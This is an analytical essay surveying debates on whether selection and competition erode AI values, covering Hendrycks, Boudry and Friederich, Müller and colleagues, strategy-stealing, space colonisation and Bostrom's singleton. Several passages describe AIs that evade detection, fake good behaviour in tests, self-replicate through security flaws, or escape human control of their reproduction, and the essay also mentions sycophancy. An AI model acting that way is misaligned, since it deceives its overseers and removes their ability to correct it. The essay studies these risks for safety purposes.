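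A reader of the essay doubted that important decisions are always so easy to get wrong, since if an all-powerful being asks you whether it should destroy everything, you only have to say no. Baker answered that this case is easy because "no" leaves every other option open. It would be much harder to decide whether humans should exist forever under some fixed definition of "human" that might be slightly off. Designing a successor seems closer to the harder case, at least for an AI that won't get another chance to change the design. Baker wouldn't be surprised if none of these particular failures occurred, and they are best read as guesses about what to look for when measuring drift in current systems.

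### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

A lineage that does have rivals faces selection as well. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development already meets the conditions for evolution by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin had reduced these to three, none of which mentions genes or living things:

- Variation: individuals differ from each other.
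- Retention: later individuals inherit some of those differences.
- Differential fitness: some variants survive and spread more than others.

Many developers make many different AIs, they copy features from earlier systems into later ones, and users adopt some systems far more than others. Hendrycks concludes from this that selection will increasingly determine what AIs are like, and that it tends to favour selfish ones. "Selfish" here means spreading at other parties' expense, with or without ill will. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers and may not believe it did anything wrong, because it was only being efficient.

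Hendrycks illustrates the mechanism with a story about companies that give their AIs a goal and some limits. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI may behave lawfully nearly all the time, but it has every option the first one has and a few more, so on average it does better. Other companies then copy the more successful approach. As the AIs prove reliable, their owners check them less, give them vaguer instructions, and eventually let them run the projects that develop new AIs. According to Hendrycks, the least constrained systems will then improve fastest and drift furthest from their original design. So even if some developers build altruistic AIs, other AIs could outcompete them.

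Suppose that the freedom to cheat is worth 1% in each round of copying, and that one AI in 1,000 has it at the start. Its numbers relative to the others grow by a factor of 1.01 per round, so it makes up half the population after n rounds, where

1.01^n = 999, which gives n ≈ 694.

That takes seven centuries if companies choose new AIs once a year, and about a month if AIs replace each other every hour. Hendrycks imagines that AIs might modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times per hour.

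Natural selection has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks devotes much of the paper to why this may not help. Animals evolve to help their relatives, who carry the same genes, and to help those who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would lead AIs to look after people whom they had surpassed in every kind of thinking. (It would be less surprising if AIs of one lineage came to help each other.)

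### Dogs are also products of selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too. They vary, they inherit their temperaments, and some leave more offspring than others. But for thousands of years people have decided which dogs breed, and owners often killed dogs that attacked people. As a result, many breeds are meek and obedient.

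Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The three conditions define it so broadly that it includes breeding, but the claim that it produces selfish creatures comes from wild nature, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between breeding and selection in the wild as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but argue that the difference strongly affects which traits it favours.

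If a hypothetical type of AI gains 1% by cheating, but inspectors find and withdraw more than about 1% of these AIs in every round, cheating becomes a net disadvantage and the type dies out. Selection continues, but it now favors AIs that don't cheat.

Boudry and Friederich think two other differences weaken the comparison between AI development and evolution in nature. Developers borrow ideas from competitors and older systems, so lines of descent mix. They also make large, deliberate changes, whereas organisms mostly change by small accidents. But neither difference by itself prevents competition from eroding values. If every company can copy its rivals' successful designs, a design that wins by dropping some value can spread even faster than it could by inheritance.

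Competition between companies need not make products worse. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. Boudry and Friederich cite the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which exposed serious security failures and led to legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its developers understand it less well than engineers understand a reactor. Aviation accidents are also easy to see, whereas a slow change in what AIs value might never cause an accident that investigators could trace back to it.

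The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that natural selection built organisms' values around their need to keep finding food and repairing themselves to stay alive. A language model has no such need. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. People select AIs for usefulness, meaning how well they satisfy their users. Heylighen therefore expects AIs to be submissive and thinks the real danger is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Chatbots have already encouraged some vulnerable people in delusions and suicidal thoughts.

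This answers the fear that AIs will evolve a desire for power more directly than the fear that their values will erode. Suppose a developer wants its AI to be honest, but users keep choosing the version that flatters them. Honesty then declines over successive versions, even though humans remain in full control and no AI becomes selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue similarly that AIs bred by an army to be lethal would be fully domesticated but not at all safe. Breeding preserves the traits that breeders reward, and competing breeders may reward traits that none of them would choose if they could all decide together.

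What counts as useful also depends on who the users are. If AIs come to do most of the buying and hiring, selection for usefulness favours whatever serves those AIs' goals.

### When breeding stops protecting people

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selfish and dominant ones would probably emerge. The two philosophers call this "going feral", by analogy with domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in software as in living things. So the dispute is largely about whether people will keep control of which AIs get copied.

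In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They argue that breeding AIs may itself lead to an ecosystem scenario, so people may lose that control.

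Farmers bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. AI developers breed for intelligence. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, selection for intelligence makes AIs better at deceiving people and escaping their control, so developers who succeed may weaken their own control. Harm doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

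Control that works nearly all the time also selects for whatever gets past it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose an unauthorised copy of an AI makes ten more copies before anyone notices, and defenders delete 95% of them. On average half a copy survives, and the line dies out. If a variant hides slightly better and defenders delete only 85% of its copies, an average of 1.5 survive and the line grows. Each copy must leave at least one surviving copy on average, the same threshold that Hanson's colonists had to meet. Once a modest improvement in hiding takes a line past that threshold, the variants that hide best leave the most copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be centralised and complete.

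Boudry objected in a commentary that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close this danger is. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, and that such tests miss rare disasters. Arithmetic supports the point about rare disasters. If a developer tests an AI in 10,000 independent situations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the AI doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

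Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which models copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. But an AI that has them could begin to evolve if its copies varied and competed.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that breeders have always worked from outward traits, and produced gentle dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but an AI, unlike a dog, might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them until it has built a successor. Boudry and Friederich had anticipated this objection and called it close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness to escape selection must already be selfish. They argued that for natural selection to cause the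 selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it.

Boudry adds that language models only appear to deceive, because their future spread doesn't depend on whether they succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of domestication. If developers choose which models to keep and build on by looking at their behaviour, a model that makes a misleadingly good impression is more likely to have descendants. It doesn't need to want descendants, just as a moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't need to want to fool a bird. This also weakens the charge of circularity somewhat, since a tendency to look good in tests could spread before any AI had a selfish motive.

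The two sides nearly agree on what to do. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and expects people will need docile AIs to hunt down any feral ones. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing what the model can do.

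### When the breeder is an AI

Even with a ban on escaped copies, people might deliberately let AIs design their successors. Boudry and Friederich think such AIs would control their own evolution, probably more than people have ever controlled theirs. They ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to the blind and bumbling process of natural selection when it could plan its successors itself. In their view, human intelligence has been taking over from natural selection for centuries, and greater intelligence should continue the trend.

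This is a good reason to doubt that AI lineages will change by blind trial and error. But planning preserves an AI's values only if the AI can tell what its successor wants, and Salib thinks the difficulty of doing so would make it hesitate to build one. Planning within each lineage also doesn't determine how the whole population changes, since even a lineage that copies its values perfectly can lose ground to one that devotes fewer resources to them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competing companies can produce outcomes that none of them intended, and researchers now use formal models of AI descent to examine when the same would happen among AIs.

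A far-sighted AI might even speed up the loss of its values by giving up in advance those that would put it at a competitive disadvantage, as Bostrom warned. Whether it has to give them up depends on how much they would really hinder it. An AI that wants libraries could build a successor that also wants libraries but waits until the competition is over to build any.

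## The view that capable agents can compete without losing their values

An AI that wants to build libraries but waits until the competition is over loses some time, but it still wants libraries. If every capable agent can wait like this, competition determines how agents behave while it lasts and has little effect on what they do with the resources they win. This is probably the strongest reply to the argument for value erosion.

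### Stealing a rival's strategy

The best-known version of this reply is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano assumes that whatever an AI with alien goals might do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with the same resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. If the AI gets rich by running factories, an AI that works for people can run the same factories and pay them the profits. The influence has to be "flexible", meaning people can put it to any use later, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

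The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could then make any mark, pretend to be the second player, and follow the same method. Both would win, which is impossible, so no such method exists. The first player in this proof uses the method without having to watch the opponent use it first. Likewise, the assumption about AI is that an equally good strategy is available from the start. This matters because waiting to copy a rival can be fatal if the rival strikes first.

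*The strategy-stealing assumption* opens with an argument by Jessica Taylor that shows what would follow. Suppose that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should expect the same final share, and people end up with 99% of the future. (The symmetry argument also needs a fixed total to share out, so that no player can shrink it by fighting.)

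Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default rather than a theorem, and spends most of the essay on eleven ways it could fail. He considers the alignment problem the most important. If people can build very capable AIs, but only ones that want paperclips, then building one helps only people who want paperclips. An AI that can't control what its successor wants faces the same problem.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised the related worry that an AI deferring to its users may take on their mistakes, including the common one of failing to understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to steal it. Christiano answered that users could give very general instructions, asking the AI to gain flexible influence and keep them in control of it, without having to choose the strategy themselves.

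People also don't have to compete themselves. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but its purpose comes from the parents' values. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will become hopelessly uncompetitive once AIs can do nearly everything better, but that human values could still do well if AIs compete on their behalf.

### A goal that weighs almost nothing

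In 2012, Carl Shulman had applied the same idea to Hanson's race for the stars. He considered two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. Hanson's model implies that a slower lineage eventually loses nearly everything at the frontier. But Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be hardly any slower, because they can behave almost exactly like Locusts until they reach the farthest galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

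Their probes do have to carry the goal with them. But a probe that can build copies of itself already needs an AI, star maps and the designs for a whole industry, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would add about one part in a billion to this. They could simply tell the probe to obey later messages from home. And data storage is a small part of a probe that also carries engines, shielding and machinery. If the rest outweighs the storage by a thousand to one, the goal adds

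10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

of the probe's mass, or one part in a trillion. Shulman took this as a rough figure for the slowdown. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days. Uneven gaps between stars, or a few unlucky collisions, would make far more difference.

This handicap is too small to decide the race, because the universe is expanding and carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) estimates that probes can reach no farther than about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. In an infinite universe without this limit, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would be too much. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before then.

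Shulman also expected the goal to survive the copying. Living things pass on their mutations, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differs from the rest. If, for illustration, each of three copies had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong, and the probe used the majority value, that value would be wrong about three times in a trillion. More copies would make errors much rarer still and take very few extra resources.

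The remaining problem is the waste that gave Hanson's paper its title, since colonists might take apart whole solar systems for a tiny gain in speed at the frontier. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would do some of this early on, because a faster start would win them more room for happy lives. But the return falls as the reachable universe fills up and each colony has fewer places left to send descendants. Colonists who want to use a solar system's resources have no reason to burn the last one. If the two civilisations then split the universe evenly, the Eudaimonians would have about half of what they could have had alone, which is a large loss but far from extinction.

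Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists who held a good part of the early frontier, provided they competed as hard as everyone else and used an oasis for their own ends only once it was too far behind the frontier to help them compete. Hanson said this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

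Shulman's calculation seems right for a probe that copies itself unchanged. It's much less clear that it holds for a lineage that keeps redesigning itself, because a perfectly copied file may not have the same effect on a new kind of mind. So the calculation works best for colonists who finish inventing before they leave. AIs that design their successors on Earth are in nearly the opposite situation, because they compete by inventing.

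Colonisation might also involve very few rounds of copying. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could use a small fraction of one solar system to launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy, then do the same for the stars inside each one. Hanson's colonists make short hops, and Sandberg points out that this allows selection to act over many more generations. Travelling 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations in hops of 10 light-years, but only about two by the direct method. A lineage that loses 2% of its relative size each generation still has 96% of it after two.

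Sandberg adds that the direct design was never optimised for speed, so competition within a civilisation might favour a different one. For instance, a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to refuel and accelerate again. But a lineage that stops so rarely would still go through few generations compared with Hanson's.

### Whether values and competition will decouple

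The general question in these cases is whether values and competition will "decouple". If they do, agents will still compete, but competition will no longer affect which values win.

AIs' values could stop changing if a single AI improves itself so quickly that it has no serious rivals, settles on a goal, and shapes the future to fit it. This could also happen among many AIs if each can build successors that share its values exactly, since the initial mix of values would then stay fixed. In a third future, AIs never learn to copy their values perfectly, and random drift and competition keep changing those values for as long as there are AIs.

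People who expect the third future start by observing that an agent that loves hard work tends to beat one that loves leisure. The strategy-stealing reply is again that a leisure-lover with enough self-control can work just as hard now and relax later. But this assumes that it can ensure, without putting itself at a disadvantage, that its later self and its successors will still want to relax. An agent that is happy for *any* successor of its own to hold power can skip that check, so it can try stranger designs and send out copies more freely. Competition therefore favours agents that don't care very much what their successors value.

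There is some historical support for this. Many countries lost the colonies they founded, yet some of those colonies became so powerful that they spread their parents' influence anyway. And the strongest societies today are not the ones that try hardest to stop their members' values from changing. (This is weak evidence about AIs, since strict societies differ from free ones in plenty of other ways, and people keep trying to leave them.)

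An agent that makes no effort to shape its successors is also at a disadvantage, because few of them will resemble it, and its indifference may be lost along with its other traits. Competition might therefore favour an intermediate amount of care. That would still be bad for an agent that wanted to keep its values exactly as they are.

Whether AIs can compete without losing their values depends largely on how hard it becomes to check that a successor shares them. Optimists expect checking to become trivial. An AI that is taking stars apart for energy could put ten times the necessary resources into checking a successor and still use a negligible share of what it has. It would have to solve alignment only once, and each later check would take little effort. Pessimists answer that the problem gets harder as minds become more complex. A superintelligence could perhaps align a human-level mind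 in five minutes, but its own successor will be at least as complicated as it is.

Suppose that checking reduces a lineage's relative size by 2% in the first generation. If that loss halves in every later generation, the lineage loses only about 4% in total, however long the competition lasts. If the loss stays at 2% per generation, the lineage's share shrinks toward nothing, as the faithful lineage's did. So strategy-stealing can work despite these losses, but only if they shrink quickly enough, and nobody knows whether they would.

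Two things favour the pessimists in the near term. One is the difficulty Salib described of finding a goal among an AI's parameters and moving it into a different system. The other is that there is most to gain from haste when much is still unclaimed, such as empty space or a new kind of AI design that nobody has fully exploited. Once everything has an owner, the average lineage can't grow, and there is less to gain from recklessness. The pressure against careful copying may therefore be strongest in the early rounds, when checking the copies is also hardest.

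If the pessimists are right, it would be a mistake to build an AI that competes through many redesigns and expect it to give people what it has won at the end.

### Races that hurt everyone and races that favour one side

Carlsmith thinks that much of the worry about competition confuses two problems with different solutions. In negative-sum competition, every participant ends up worse off, by its own values, than it would under some available agreement. The parents with second jobs are in this position, and a rule can help them. When strategy-stealing fails, one side has an advantage *because of* what it values, and there may be no agreement that both sides prefer. For example, it's hard to see what anyone could offer a creature that values competing for its own sake. Carlsmith's complaint about Alexander's essay was based on this distinction.

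A toy model shows the difference. Two rivals each own half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second, empty galaxy. Each burns some of what it owns to get there, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If one burns *a* and the other burns *b*, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

galaxies. When both want as much as possible, each does best by burning 0.25, which is half of what it had. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, they would have finished with nearly 1 each. The race destroys a quarter of everything, yet neither side's values lose ground to the other's. A paperclip maximiser and a lover of happy lives would both have good reason to sign the agreement.

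If one of the rivals instead has locust-like values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, it doesn't regard what it burns as a loss, so it burns its whole 0.5. The other rival's best response is to burn about 0.21. This wins it 29% of the new galaxy, for a total of 0.59, while the locust takes 71% and starts burning that to reach the next one. If the other rival copied the locust and burned everything, it would do even worse, because it would win half of the new galaxy and own nothing else, for a total of 0.5. It is able to copy the locust's strategy, but the strategy is only worth using for an agent that doesn't regard burned resources as a loss.

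The model assumes that burning more always wins a larger share, no matter how much both sides have already burned. Whether that is true in space depends partly on physics.

### What extra speed is worth

The energy needed to bring a probe of mass *m* up to speed *v* is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and *c* is the speed of light. At 0.99 of light speed, γ is about 7.1, and the probe needs about 6.1 times the energy contained in its own mass. At 0.999, γ is about 22.4 and the figure is 21.4. The faster probe therefore takes 3.5 times as much energy and goes 0.9% faster.

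The probe also needs fuel to stop. By Sandberg's formula for braking with a perfect rocket, the launch mass rises from 14 times the payload to 45 times, so the total energy goes up about elevenfold.

A rival might gladly accept this trade-off, bad as it sounds. Over four light-years, the faster probe arrives 13 days earlier. Over a million light-years, it arrives about 9,000 years earlier, which would secure the galaxy if whoever arrives first keeps it. For a payload of 500 tonnes, the elevenfold increase means converting roughly another 430,000 tonnes of matter into energy, a tiny fraction of the Sun's mass of about 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes. Anyone who can convert matter so efficiently would readily do this, as long as the other side stayed at 99% of the speed of light.

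The other side would speed up too. Once both travel at 0.999 of the speed of light, the next step is 0.9999, which needs 3.3 times as much kinetic energy and adds only 0.09% to the speed. Each further nine takes about three times as much energy as the last and saves about a tenth as much time. No probe can outrun light, so one travelling at 0.999 can never lose a race of a million light-years by more than about 1,000 years.

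Damage may stop the race sooner. Even thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation on a fast probe, and Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, between 0.99 and 0.999 of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could reach a γ of about 96. Once both sides are at the limit, neither can go faster by using more energy. Sandberg concludes that powering a very fast expansion would use only a tiny part of the resources it could reach.

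Even if Hanson's colonists can't go any faster, they could still waste resources by sending more probes in the hope that one arrives first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets and notes that they can use up any amount of resources. A locust would willingly keep sending them. So the speed limit makes it unlikely that rivals would burn galaxies for speed, but it doesn't rule out burning them to send more probes.

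Small differences also look more dangerous in Sandberg's analysis than in Shulman's. If two groups start from the same place, know each other's plans and haven't reached a speed limit, the richer one can send slightly faster probes to all the same targets and win every one, even with a lead of only four days. Shulman's Eudaimonians are safe only because luck along the way matters more than a four-day lead, or because both sides have already reached the limit.

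After the race, the owners have to hold on to what they won. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented on Carlsmith's talk that even if nobody restrained the locusts, they would destroy only about 20% of the future's expected value. Greenblatt put the chance that defence is much easier than attack in space at about 80%. The arithmetic treats the loss as close to nothing if defence is easier and close to everything if it isn't:

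0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

So the 20% is a gamble between two extremes. Greenblatt wasn't forecasting that locusts would take a fifth of the universe.

Distance is the main reason to think defence is easier. An attacker has to carry its weapons between the stars, while an owner can build them on the spot. But the most efficient structures may be huge and unable to dodge, and an owner that has to give them up sacrifices a lot for safety. Sandberg assumes that nobody would invade, because an owner could destroy its resources before the invader got them. He makes an exception for invaders that want something other than resources, which would include an agent that enjoyed the destruction.

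The estimate also seems to leave out the unclaimed space. Defence that takes few resources protects whatever an agent already has, including what the locusts hold. If locusts started out with half of the resources and settled half of the universe, they could keep that half forever, and 20% would be far too low. The figure is more reasonable as a guess about how much extra the locusts could win by being locusts if they start out rare.

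### Advantages that a rival cannot copy

An agent's values can also put it at a disadvantage against rivals less strange than locusts. Carlsmith lists several ways this could happen. In some of them, the agent can't put off acting on its values until it has won, because they apply to how it competes. Refusing to lie is one such value. If the winning strategy involves creating a great many minds that suffer, a paperclip maximiser can use it without losing anything it cares about, but an agent that hates suffering can't.

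Some agents also care about things that are easy to break. An AI that wants paperclips could threaten people with an engineered plague, and Christiano points out that an AI protecting those people has no equivalent threat. (Machines may be vulnerable too, since they rely on power stations and chip factories.) He thought people could, in an extreme case, go into cold storage until the danger had passed, though most would hate it. People can also be persuaded, and if it's easier to talk them into "make the universe as complex as possible" than into something subtle, the simple ideology can spread by persuasion in a way the subtle one can't.

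Carlsmith's list includes agents that save resources by not guarding against value drift, and the debate about decoupling depends on this case. Christiano calls drift between generations the most obvious way that strategy-stealing has failed in the past. For example, a 16th-century nobleman with very particular wishes for the 21st century had almost no way to make them come true. Christiano worries less about drift than about alignment, partly because he expects machines to make most decisions before long, and machines, unlike people, don't have to hand over to a new generation. But that helps only if machines can stay competitive without replacing themselves, and so far developers have replaced each model within months.

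Less thoughtful agents may also have an advantage. An agent that never asks whether its plan is wrong, even by its own standards, can launch its probes while others are still thinking. Greenblatt thinks this could be as serious a problem as the locusts.

Recklessness can win even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a careful rival values its own victory at 3, the other side's victory at 2, and a disaster that ruins both at 0. A reckless rival values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. Each gets one chance to gamble, with a 60% chance of winning outright and a 40% chance of disaster, and the careful rival goes first. If neither gambles, each has an even chance of winning.

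The reckless rival will gamble if it gets the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The careful rival can predict this. It can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it waits, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if it gambles first, and 2 if it gives up immediately, so it gives up. There is no disaster or waste, and no agreement would have been better for both. But the careful rival still loses, and it can't copy the other's threat, because everyone knows it would rather give up than carry it out. Taylor's symmetry argument doesn't apply here because the total is not fixed, and one rival cares more than the other about not destroying it.

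None of this shows that the winners will usually have bad values. Carlsmith admits that it's slightly unfair to search every possible value system for one that beats yours, since the real competition may never produce it. A rival might also be held back by its own scruples or by fragile things it wants to protect. There is also no single ranking of competitiveness. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

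But locust-like values can develop gradually. An agent that spends a very long time gathering power to build libraries may come to like power a little for its own sake, and if that makes it compete slightly harder, selection favours the change. The long wait would then wear away the agent's desire to build libraries. Carlsmith is hopeful that agreements can prevent many negative-sum races, and he is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. But he concludes that the best futures would probably require someone to stop such agents from arising or growing too strong.

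## The view that only a single ruling power could stop the loss

To stop locust-like agents, a power has to be stronger than they are and stay stronger. Bostrom argued for such a power in 2004, in the later part of the paper about the mindless uploads. Agents that put everything into growth win because conditions favour growth, but laws and customs also affect who prospers. A trait that holds an agent back under one set of rules may help it under another, so whoever makes the rules can change what selection favours. Bostrom saw no reason to respect the winners under the default rules, since a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals without the outcome being good.

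Bostrom thought that only a "singleton" could keep such rules in force. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control such things as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Looser arrangements would also qualify, such as a moral code that coordinated the whole world without a government. A code could spread that far if it required its followers to favour one another, because once enough agents followed it, the rest would do better by joining.

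### Changing what selection rewards

The first of two remedies Bostrom considers is to prevent agents that care only about growth from arising. He thinks this can't work on its own, because some people already have such preferences. At most, it could help in particular cases, for example through laws against building powerful AIs that are hostile to human values.

The other remedy is to change the rules so that eudaemonic agents can compete. A ruler could ban minds from outsourcing their abilities, but a ban would give up the benefits of outsourcing. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents. The efficient agents don't have to disappear, because robots that feel nothing might own a growing share of the world and still leave everyone else with more than they would otherwise have had.

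The tax could be quite small. Take the earlier pair of lineages, a careless one that doubles each generation and a faithful one that multiplies by 1.96. Suppose a ruler takes a fraction *t* of what the careless lineage owns at the end of each generation and gives it to the faithful one, which started the generation with a share *p* of all resources. The shares stay fixed if

2(1 − t) = 1.96 + 2t(1 − p)/p,

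which gives t = 0.02p. If each lineage has half, a tax of 1% per generation is enough to hold the balance for as long as the ruler collects it.

But the ruler must be able to tell the lineages apart. If an AI can convincingly pretend to love books, it can collect the subsidy and spend it on growth.

### Why smaller powers fail

Agents who value leisure or art could pay for them out of their own resources, without a ruler, but Bostrom gives three reasons why this may not be enough. The efficient agents may grow strong enough to take what the others own, by force or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. The owners' values may change over time, or their descendants may not share them. And many agents may want minds that value leisure or art to exist in the distant future, while each leaves the funding to others. Suppose a million agents want this, and each unit that one of them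 gives produces three units of benefit, shared equally among them. The giver gets back only three millionths of a unit, so nobody gives, although everyone would gain if they all did.

A single country could solve these problems at home with the tax. Both of its lineages would then multiply by 1.98 each generation. But if a neighbour has no such tax and only careless agents, it doubles, so the country that protects its faithful lineage grows 1% slower than its neighbour. After 200 generations its relative size has fallen to

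0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

of what it was. Bostrom's way of putting this is that selection would "reemerge at a higher level". Countries now compete as the lineages did, and those that protect something other than growth fall behind or drop the policy. A singleton has no rivals, so there is no higher level at which selection could punish it.

This central step in Bostrom's argument assumes that the policy reduces growth and that the country's rivals refuse to adopt the same tax. Rivals might adopt it if they want to protect the same things.

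### The danger of acting late

Selection is hard to notice early on. In the earlier example of AIs that gain 1% per round from being free to cheat, the cheaters make up only 1% of the population after 232 rounds, a third of the time they need to reach half. By the time the change is obvious, a ruler would have to tax or restrain agents that hold much of the world's wealth and perhaps most of its weapons. Bostrom could see no practical and ethical way to remove such agents once they exist.

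Space colonisation makes delay riskier, because colonists who have already left may be impossible to catch. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it knows how to keep itself stable. It could then give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that the colonist's offspring must share that desire. As technology improved, the law would require stricter checks on each new generation, and the chance of defection would approach zero.

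The singleton's checks must make each probe's chance of defecting fall faster than the number of probes grows, not just approach zero. If a singleton launches 1,000 probes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defector is 0.1%. With a million equally reliable probes, the chance is 63%. One defector might do little harm if the loyal colonies could contain it, but in an empty region it could start the race that the singleton existed to prevent.

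Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. People have gone from living in bands to city-states to nations, and now have some worldwide institutions. Better surveillance and lie detection could continue this trend, though cryptography could hinder it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, might create a singleton much more abruptly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it.

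### Why such an order could last

No government has lasted more than a small fraction of the time that these arguments cover. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper calls this "lock-in". A feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was really uncertain and then most of the possibilities drop away.

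In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how a dominant power might stop the loss with a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then give the AGI control of the police and the army, or build military and police AIs that obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would also store copies of the original AGI in several places, so that as the working AIs learn and change, it could reload a copy and ask whether they still serve the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle a constitutional dispute, instead of relying on the Supreme Court's reading of what they wrote.

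Storage is the easiest part. Suppose the government keeps five copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces whatever it loses at the end of the year. A single copy would last about a century on average. The chance of losing all five in the same year is

0.01^5 = 10⁻¹⁰,

or about once in ten billion years. This holds only if the accidents are independent. A civil war could destroy all five vaults together, and so could an official who ordered it. Stored copies therefore protect values from accidents much better than from decisions.

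A reloaded copy of the original AI could also catch small losses that add up over many generations, since it would judge every later AI by the same standard. But it may not understand what it is judging. If Madison and Hamilton were brought back to rule on a dispute about computer networks, they would need a long briefing, and the people briefing them might be parties to the dispute. An early AGI would have the same difficulty with successors much more capable than itself, and those successors might have learned which answers it approves of.

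MacAskill also expects the usual causes of political change to weaken. Digital rulers wouldn't die of old age. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. New inventions would eventually stop upsetting the order, because a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would have few left to make. A world government would also have no outsiders to overthrow it.

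A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, their chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Because each period is twice as long as the last, ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years. If every period lasted ten years, they would have the same chance of holding power for just one century. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the point of no return could come before anyone is able to make an order permanent.

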